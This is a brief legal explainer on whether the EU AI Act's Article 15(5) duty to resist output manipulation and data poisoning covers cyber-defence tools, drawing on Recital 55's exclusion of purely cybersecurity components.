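The EU's AI Act imposes a binding duty to guard against poisoning, but this duty probably does not cover most cyber-defence tools. Article 15(5), as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their output, where appropriate with measures against data poisoning. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A spam filter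 or a threat-intelligence assistant would therefore normally fall outside the duty, even at a power company. A system with another purpose as well could still be covered, such as one that watches for intruders and also shuts down equipment to protect workers.
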